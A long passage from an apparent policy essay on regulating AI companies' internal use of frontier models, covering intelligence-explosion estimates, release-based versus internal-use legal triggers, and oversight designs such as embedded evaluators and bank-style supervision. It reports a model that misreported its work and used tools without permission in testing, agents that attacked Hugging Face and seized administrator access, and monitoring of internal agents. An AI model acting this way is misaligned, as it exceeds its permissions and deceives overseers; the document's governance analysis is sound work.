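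The errors may also go the other way. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and a smarter researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones cannot. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of authors on papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

Experiments and training runs could slow the loop as well. If experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion isn't possible. A large training run can take three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models such a delay as the time between an improvement and the faster research that results. A company might shorten the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far this could go.

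### What has happened in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, tested whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes from a given growth in research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- the growth in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score;
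- the index points that a company gains from a given growth in efficiency, about 6.5.

Acceleration sustains itself if each extra index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Between early 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and the company's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", although they seem to be strengthening.

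The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a newer estimate of a tenfold yearly gain when all stages of development are counted. Using the tenfold figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent that staff reports imply. But staff probably overestimate their gains. If AI had only doubled their productivity, which is the upper end of what technical workers reported in a METR survey, the implied figure would be about 4 percent, below the threshold on either estimate. Spending on AI research labour has also been rising fast, which would push the threshold back up. The calculation can't rule out that the threshold is close.

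Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

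Automating a large share of the work does not necessarily make research much faster. If the 26 percent took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining 74 percent. This limit is called Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck. In September, Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, but that does not rule out a smaller or more recent speed-up.

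The limit also weakens fast as automation spreads. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, research could go ten times as fast. AI's share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so the present figure is a poor guide to next year's.

Anthropic made these measurements itself, a weakness that bears directly on regulation. It used its own models to examine internal records, including Slack messages, and rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic's earlier judgement, in February, that its models posed very low risk from automated research was weaker still. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that the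 survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

Forecasts vary widely. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put it at 8 percent. In May, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, which has long expected fast progress, titled its November update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All* (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). These are opinions about an event with no precedent, and some of the forecasters work for companies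 that would profit from it.

### How far behind would outsiders be?

Even a moderate acceleration would change what outsiders can learn from a release. In the earlier example, the company has six months between internal use and release to develop something better. If efficiency doubles every four months, its newest system will be about 2.8 times (2^(6/4)) as efficient as the model it releases. If efficiency doubles every month, its newest system will be 64 times (2^6) as efficient.

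| When outsiders learn about a system | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| At release, after six months | 2.8 times behind | 64 times behind |
| In a quarterly summary, after three months | 1.7 times behind | 8 times behind |
| In a report after 15 days | 1.1 times behind | 1.4 times behind |

The four-month column is close to the present pace. On Chan and colleagues' calculated path, a six-month-old model would be about 2.7 times behind at the start and about 50 times behind by the seventeenth month, even though the company had neither moved the release date nor deliberately hidden anything. A report published at release would still describe the released model accurately, but a regulator would learn much less from it about the systems then in use inside the company.

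These multiples measure efficiency. A company that is 64 times ahead can run 64 times as many copies on the same chips, but the figure doesn't show whether any copy can do something new and harmful. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration will probably be narrow at first, limited to fields such as software and mathematics where a computer can quickly check an answer. A company could then be far ahead in programming while its models remained ordinary at running a business or persuading people. That would make a coup less likely, though programming skill carries over to hacking.

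### Can the law wait until someone proves the premises?

Defenders of the release trigger can fairly say that nobody has shown that AI progress will become self-reinforcing, or that control would fail if it did. The wide intervals around *r* and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues support them. On this view, a scenario that depends on several uncertain steps is not a good enough reason for a legislature to regulate internal use.

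How certain a legislature needs to be depends on the duty. Requiring a licence for each internal model would delay all research, so a legislature should have strong evidence before doing it. Quarterly summaries would cost a large developer only about $400,000 a year, which would be worth spending for some warning of an intelligence explosion if the chance of one this decade were even a few percent.

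The companies also hold the necessary evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Chan and colleagues list what a regulator would need to know: how companies divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, what fraction of research contributions AI makes, and how fast efficiency improves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that outsiders may find it hard to detect an explosion or rule one out in advance, and that the data come almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. Anyone who wants the law to wait for proof but opposes a duty to report is relying on the companies to volunteer that proof.

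The reply therefore survives against licences and routine halts. It fails against reporting.

### Would reports arrive too late?

Another reply accepts that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous but doubts that imposing duties before release would help. If capability doubled every month, a summary officials received in April could describe a system the company had already replaced twice. Officials would then need time to read it, ask questions and decide what to do. Chan and colleagues themselves expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking.

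On their own path, though, the early stages are slow enough to observe. A company that reported every three months would file five reports before progress became ten times as fast. By the fourth, at the end of the first year, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.5 months to about two. A competent official could see that trend if the reports included it. In a much faster explosion, such as the table's *r* = 1.6 case, the company might file only three reports before doublings took a few weeks, so a regulator would have to recognise the acceleration from very little information.

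Existing reports would probably not reveal an intelligence explosion in either case. Chan and colleagues find that the current rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in research or do not specify which indicators a company must report. In California, a company could comply without disclosing how much of its research AI does. Defenders of the release trigger are right that nobody should rely on these rules to detect an explosion. But that is not a reason to prefer their trigger, which would give officials even less information, and give it later.

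The companies' own staff may also have trouble keeping up. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of the month's billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. That may be a sensible way to divide the work, but it means that human review of these agents already depends on other AI systems choosing the right 50 cases, and the number of agents could grow much faster than the staff.

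### Would the work move abroad?

If one country limits how fast companies may automate their research, a rival elsewhere can continue. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has made a similar point about companies, that a pause by a single laboratory would simply change who leads. The problem is harder if, as Koonin suspects, countries could not verify a treaty. A country that slowed its own companies and could not check anyone else's might lose influence over the technology without becoming any safer.

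This is the strongest of the objections to limits on development itself. In response, Anthropic proposes a verifiable mechanism that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together, but no such mechanism exists. Until one does, a national limit on the pace of research has a serious drawback that its supporters have to justify.

A duty to report gives a company much less reason to leave, since it doesn't slow the research. A release trigger also doesn't protect a country against an intelligence explosion in a foreign laboratory, where the first visible sign might be an attack or an ultimatum. Chan and colleagues worry that the prospect alone of one country gaining a lead this way could push its rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action. Reports to a government could increase that risk if they leaked, which is a good reason to keep the details confidential.

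### Does the danger wait for deployment?

The most fundamental objection comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and safety rules slow it further in risky fields such as medicine. A better model in a laboratory therefore does not give anyone much power until people deploy it.

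Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people would hand important decisions to an untested system. They argue that, long before then, it would have to prove reliable in less important work, where its faults would show. They would put more effort into making society resilient to accidents and misuse, and less into restricting who may build powerful models.

There is good evidence that AI adoption is slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Chan and colleagues concede that even a superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because scientific experiments and supply chains for special materials take time. An intelligence explosion in software would therefore probably not transform the world economy within a year.

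But an AI company is an unusual adopter because it builds the tool, employs the people who understand it best and needs no outside customer's approval to use it. Anthropic's rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is far faster than the adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in hospitals or banks. A system may also quickly earn the track record they expect, mostly in work that only the company sees. The July attack on Hugging Face required no adoption outside OpenAI.

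Their argument is therefore a weak defence of the release trigger in particular. If risk arises when people use AI, it arises on 1 February in the example, when the company starts using the model for its own research, and customers only add to it in August. Slow adoption elsewhere would give governments some time between an explosion inside a company and its effects on everyone else, but they could use that time only if they knew the explosion had happened.

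## Does a release trigger encourage companies to keep their best models inside?

Outsiders mostly learn how capable the best AI has become when a company chooses to release it. Under a pure release trigger, a company can avoid regulatory duties, and perhaps a delay, by keeping its best model for its own research instead of selling it. Kwon and Casper warn that if oversight concentrates on release, the most capable systems may stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest. The law would then widen the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one outsiders can use.

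Kwon and Casper offer no example of a company doing this. Whether one would depends on what release is worth to it.

### What does a company save by staying inside?

Suppose a new model earns *v* more profit a week than the one it replaces, for the *T* weeks until rivals catch up. The law costs *C* in staff time and fees and delays the release by *D* weeks. Release has other costs, *S*, such as building filters against misuse and taking staff off research. The company gains by releasing if

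*v* × (*T* − *D*) > *C* + *S*

Dean Ball, a co-author of the paper on entity-based regulation, thinks *T* is short. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that a model stays at the frontier for only a few months after release before competition reduces profit margins. Each week of delay therefore shortens the time the company has to recover its costs.

The table uses invented figures: $200 million a week for 20 weeks, and $2 million to write a report.

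| Duty at release | Cost of complying | Profit lost by waiting | Net gain if other costs are $1 billion | Net gain if other costs are $3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $3.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Report | $2 million | $0 | $3.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Report and 30-day review | $2 million | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Report and 60-day review | $2 million | $1.7 billion | $1.3 billion | −$1.2 billion |

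For a company with many customers, waiting for review costs hundreds of times more than the paperwork. The paperwork costs more than the wait only when sales are tiny, as for a research laboratory that would earn $1 million from its first release. If the larger company's other costs were $1 billion, the law would have to delay release by about 15 weeks before keeping the model inside became cheaper. If they were $3.5 billion, a 30-day review would be enough, because release was already barely worthwhile. A company could reduce the loss from waiting by submitting the model for review while still building its safeguards.

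The American laws now in force require reports at release, not reviews. A large developer in California that keeps a model in-house must still file its internal-use summaries, so it avoids little more than preparing a transparency report. In Europe it may not avoid even that. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the AI Act. Requiring approval before release would give companies a much stronger reason to keep models in-house. The American AI Security Act, with up to 60 days of review, corresponds to the last row of the table.

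Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that the other drawbacks of release will grow while the benefits shrink. Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, points out that a public model needs misuse filters, interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, and training in skills such as designing slides. AI research requires none of these, and working on them slows it down. He also expects companies to fear a public backlash if each release threatens more jobs, and to expect more money from reaching superintelligence first than from selling today's models. If he is right, more models will resemble those in the last column, where even a modest legal delay can determine whether a company releases a model.

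### The AI Futures Project's case for a small gap

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that safety advocates may be doing harm by delaying releases. It contends that a delay comes too late to correct goals a model has inherited from its predecessor inside the company, and that it deprives everyone else of several benefits.

Releasing a model opens it to outside scrutiny. People who use it learn what it can do, which gives society more time to react. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the intelligence explosion, which contributes to the lack of effective action. Release also makes power less concentrated, because many people then have nearly the same capabilities as the leading company. It lets more defenders guard against misuse, gives outside safety researchers better models to study, and supports tools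 that help people reason and coordinate. According to the post, giving access only to a few selected partners misses most of these benefits.

The post acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces misuse over weeks or months, but describes the effect over one to five years as unclear and the long-run effect as likely bad. A company could try to keep defenders permanently ahead by never releasing anything near the frontier, but it would need discipline and would lose a lot of revenue, and a later jump in public capability could catch society unprepared. The biggest concern about release, according to the post, is that rivals could use the model for their own AI research or train on its outputs. Blocking requests for frontier AI research might reduce this problem.

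The post recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. It would prefer that companies release models nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that research. These views are tentative, and the post includes a note that it is less polished than the project's usual work.

The post lists the EU AI Act, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and liability for harm as measures that might widen the gap. SB 53 is a weak example, because a company can write its report during testing without delaying the release, and the post gives no instance of a delay. The point about liability is out of date. The post assumed that liability would not affect internal use because internal use causes no direct harm, but a few weeks later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and California has sued over the attack.

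The post therefore gives defenders of the release trigger a good argument for keeping duties at release light and quick. But it is an equally good argument for some duty on internal use, because a company gains less by keeping its best model inside if it has to account for the model either way. The post does not support a rule that puts every duty at release.

Patel goes further and would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had used that model for at least 90 days. If a company's monitors can't catch a customer designing a bioweapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents poisoning the training data of the next model. He claims that any problem a company must solve before public use is one it must also solve before letting a model build its successor. That is too strong, because a company can vet its staff but not millions of strangers,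 some of whom will try hard to get around the safeguards. A model could therefore be too risky to sell but still acceptable for closely supervised work.

### What drove the release decisions of 2026?

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using its Mythos model in February. On 7 April the company published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, but did not put the model on general sale. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. It gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before other developers had similar models.

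Anthropic made this decision because of security worries, and wrote that even its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety commitments, did not require it. The decision also spared the company little legal work, because the partners' access had probably already triggered SB 53's transparency report requirement, and the system card was the same kind of document.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to release Mythos earlier. In October, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the critic Gary Marcus complains that Anthropic added some guardrails and then sold the model to anyone who could pay, and compares the episode to OpenAI's 2019 claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous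 to release. Even on his reading, the motive was commercial rather than legal.

#### GPT-6 Astra

Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and paying users over the following days. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that it reached Business and Pro customers a day later. A company that hides its most dangerous models would presumably have hidden this one. Security worries may explain why OpenAI staged the release, but its speed suggests that commercial interests kept the stages short.

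#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. In internal tests, the model had sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Safety was the stated reason, but shelving the model also made commercial sense, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work.

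Jain says OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This policy resembles a release trigger, because a model can fail the test for release and remain available inside the company. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6. That shows continued development, but not that staff used the model for research. OpenAI had also just paused training and tool use for its most capable models after a separate incident, which involved a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

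The shelving kept the product line in-house only until November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying users and through its API. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes it as the company's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. According to the incentive argument, a company would be especially keen to keep such a model to itself.

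#### Has a legal duty ever kept a model inside?

None of these three decisions followed from a duty in an AI law, and neither did the government's two holds in June: the export-control halt on Anthropic's models and the reported White House pressure on OpenAI. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal negotiations ended both holds within weeks, but the holds still gave companies a reason to be wary of releasing models.

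No company is known to have kept a model in-house to avoid paperwork, but this is only moderate evidence against the incentive argument. The American laws are new and undemanding, and a company that did this would have no reason to announce it.

Danger is a more plausible reason for companies to keep future models inside. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* summarises a November Axios investigation, based on more than two dozen sources, in which insiders debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

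Anthropic's most recent steps come closer to what *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has paused general release of new frontier models, but has also pushed back full internal use of one model and delayed the training of another by at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay. No law required these steps, and Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates.

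### How large is the gap?

The best available figure for the gap between internal and public models covers only Anthropic. In November, METR published a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, including a chart of its internal and public models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compared the two sets of models day by day from late February to late September and found an average gap of about 5 points. Accounting for the weeks when a government halt made one public model, Fable, unavailable raised the average only slightly, to 5.4 points.

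Anthropic's models had been gaining roughly 15 points a year on this scale, so a 5-point gap would be about four months of progress. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimates that the pace has since doubled, which would make the gap about two months. Brinton's estimate may be low because the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and a smaller team may have had it earlier.

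A gap of two to four months is shorter than the six months OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it, so there is no sign yet that companies are keeping models inside for longer. But the gap has already affected what outsiders can conclude. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi observes that someone who saw only the public models in METR's chart could argue that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from a jump at Mythos. That is hard to argue once the internal models are included. As the lag calculation showed, a gap of the same length hides more capability when progress is faster.

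### What pushes companies to release?

Competition limits how long a company can profitably hold back a model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company withheld a model for half a year, a rival would probably release one as good. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed".

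Investors add to the pressure to release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. In its filing for the listing, it warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Ball argues that data centre builders are counting on customers around the world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve only the hundred or so companies that a government allowed to use the best models.

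These pressures push companies to keep releasing models, but not necessarily their best ones. A company can satisfy customers and investors with a model slightly better than its rivals' and keep a much better one for research. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* cites an Axios report, based on unnamed insiders, that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones. Running a model for customers also uses chips that could otherwise run research. As AI does more of that research, those chips become more valuable inside the company, and customers would have to pay more to make release worthwhile.

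## Which designs lie between release-only duties and control of development?

A law can cover a model that a company keeps for its own research without requiring officials to approve that research. Entity-based regulation places duties on the company, so the date of a release hardly matters. Other designs start a duty when the company uses a model in a particular way, or change who checks the company's reports. A legislature can combine these designs, as California did in SB 53 with a computing threshold, a revenue test and a reporting calendar.

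### Duties that follow the company

The sample statute in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because plans count, a well-funded laboratory could have duties before it had trained a model. The test doesn't depend on revenue, so it would also cover a laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act would impose few duties on such a laboratory.

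They suggest, for example, that the company regularly disclose whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying. Between those disclosures, it might also have to report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. Suppose the company in the earlier example lets its internal model rewrite the code that trains its successor in March. The company would have to disclose this whether it regarded the change as an upgrade or an experiment, and nobody would need to decide whether the March model is a new model or a modified version of the February one.

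Some risks come from a company's practices or from its models in combination, rather than from any single model. A company might fail to guard a secret training method, or it might run a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons alongside a weaker model that has it. A report on either model at its release would not cover the danger the two pose together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take the idea from finance. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, while a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. American law therefore regulates banks largely as companies, but regulates each drug separately. A model that its developer keeps retraining and connecting to new tools is more like the bank's product.

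A developer could try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold. Banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and with so few frontier developers an evasion would be obvious. A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend much less. At the rental price used earlier, a training run at the 10^26 threshold costs about $140 million, so a company could in principle complete several in a year for under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier.

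They also leave open how demanding the duties should be. The options they give range from disclosure, to a mandatory chief risk officer, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive.

### Duties that follow the use

Kwon and Casper list functional triggers that could start a duty, including reliance on a system's work, access to sensitive infrastructure, and running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's cyber tests in July would have met the last of these conditions.

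A trigger based on inference compute, the computing used to run a model, is easier to check. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 10^24 operations for running a model internally, a hundredth of the training threshold. Reaching it would take about 29,000 chip-days on H100-class chips at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier.

| Chips running the model from 1 February | Time to reach the threshold | Date |
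|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | Early February |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Early March |
| 100 | 290 days | Mid-November |

In the last row, a small team's research agent would reach the threshold only three months after the product went on sale. The law would also have to count all variants of a model together, or the company could divide the running time among them. Another advantage of the limit, according to Kwon and Casper, is that it caps how long a valuable model can run before security requirements apply.

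A duty could also start when tests reveal a specified ability, such as sophisticated deception or advanced skill in biology. Kwon and Casper warn that companies might train models to pass the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings regulation, companies have a reason not to look for it. A legislature could reduce that incentive by requiring the tests on fixed dates. Hiding the test questions from companies would make it harder to train models to pass, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts.

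### Reports without a veto

The lightest compulsory design requires developers to report on internal use to a regulator that cannot forbid that use. California and New York have already enacted this design. Kwon and Casper would strengthen it by requiring developers to submit the underlying test data, setting criteria for an adequate assessment, and specifying in advance what happens when a report shows certain capabilities.

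OpenAI proposed something similar in June, in a blueprint for a federal framework. Khan (2026) examines it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology. Certified outside bodies would periodically assess developers above set capability thresholds. Priorities for assessment would include highly capable internal deployments and progress towards AI that improves itself. The findings would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI would also have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but could not block them.

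Khan's main criticism is that most of what the blueprint relies on does not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure self-improvement, and there are almost no qualified assessors. But the blueprint's plan to override state laws could take effect at once, so Congress might end SB 53's requirements years before their replacement worked. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments sooner and more independently than a new private industry could. The blueprint, which OpenAI wrote a month before its unreleased prototype attacked Hugging Face, requires critical safety incidents to be reported only if they involve "deployed models".

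Illinois has gone further than California in checking compliance. MINT Research reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, and that from 2028 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A company that meets the revenue test is covered whether or not it plans a release that year.

### Supervision on the model of banks

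Kwon and Casper describe a range of continuous oversight, from auditable records of every change to a system to regular visits by the regulator. Bank supervision is near the most intensive end of that range. Examiners work inside the largest American banks all year and read internal documents as the banks produce them. When examiners find a weak practice, they tell the bank confidentially, and its board must address it. Koonin, who opposes limits on development, supports this kind of confidential government access.

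Supervision of an AI company would start when it passed a size threshold and continue regardless of what it released. An examiner at OpenAI could have learned on 5 July, without waiting for a filing, that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service.

Banking also shows how the design fails. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Examiners had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time. Confidential pressure can also go too far. In the 2010s, payday lenders complained that examiners had privately pushed banks to drop them as customers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation settled their lawsuit in 2019 and acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies.

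### What have the companies put into practice?

In September, Amodei and Altman each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 29 September, executives of six companies, including theirs, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- Technical controls, with monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
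- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent board committee that receives both sets of findings.

The accord begins to apply during training, before any release, so its signatories can't easily argue that oversight at that stage is impractical. But it is voluntary and names no common auditor or test method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump called the approach "self-policing". An interagency Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October.

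#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

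SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it, but Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, the first evaluator it named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind.

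#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the broadest published scope. Six people will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls, including during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

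Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, partly because none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had proposed a broad survey, but its first assessment there covers a single large training run. According to Zvi, Transluce will not be able to publish results about internal-only models, which a release trigger misses. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

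OpenAI had also dismissed three safety staff in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, employees may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

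METR therefore has wide access at one company and narrow access at another because the companies agreed to different terms. A statute could set a minimum level of access for both.

### How do the designs compare?

The table rates how strongly each argument for a release trigger counts against each design. The last column shows whether the design would help officials notice an intelligence explosion. The table assumes that both kinds of trigger lead only to a reporting duty. For comparison, it also includes a power to stop work.

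| Design | Observability | Research freedom | Speculative harm | Overreach | Helps to notice an explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-based disclosure | Some | Little | Little | Some | Yes, if it covers AI's role in research |
| Internal-use report, no veto | Some | Little | Little | Little | Only if it covers AI's role in research |
| Functional trigger | Much | Some | Little | Some | Yes, if the company reports it promptly |
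| Inference-compute trigger | Some | Some | Little | Little | Yes, at an early stage |
| Bank-style supervision | Little | Some | Some | Much | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on access | Little | Little | Little | Depends on access |
| White House accord | Much | Little | Little | Little | Hardly |
| Power to stop work | Much | Much | Much | Much | No |

Every reporting design limits observability because officials must rely on the company's own account. A spending test or a computing trigger determines only whether and when the duty applies. Functional triggers make observation harder because the company also decides when its staff began to rely on a model. Compliance with the accord is also hard to observe because no public body checks whether the signatories keep their promises.

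Functional triggers place some burden on research because staff have to judge each new use. Computing triggers do too, because they catch harmless experiments that happen to be large. Resident examiners take up researchers' time and can demand changes. They also cost more than a required report, so a legislature needs better evidence of danger to justify them.

The scores in the overreach column depend on how much discretion officials get. Officials could stretch the phrase "consequential work." Entity-based regulation gives the government a list of companies on which it could later impose heavier duties. Evaluators have no public power to abuse. Supervision scores worst of the intermediate designs because supervisors apply pressure in private, as the payday lenders found.

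An intelligence explosion driven by AI systems doing research requires running many of them, so a company that moved its chips from customers to internal research would soon cross a computing threshold. Once every chip was busy, the operations count would stay level even as better software got more research out of each operation, so regulators would learn less from it. A power to stop work does not help officials detect a problem, since they can use it only after someone has told them about one.

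Most of the objections in the table depend on an official being able to refuse permission, so they hardly apply to a quarterly report. Those that do apply concern false or empty filings, trade secrets and compelled speech. Supervision falls in between, because an examiner with no formal power to halt a project can still cause problems for a company that continues it.

### The case against even the light designs

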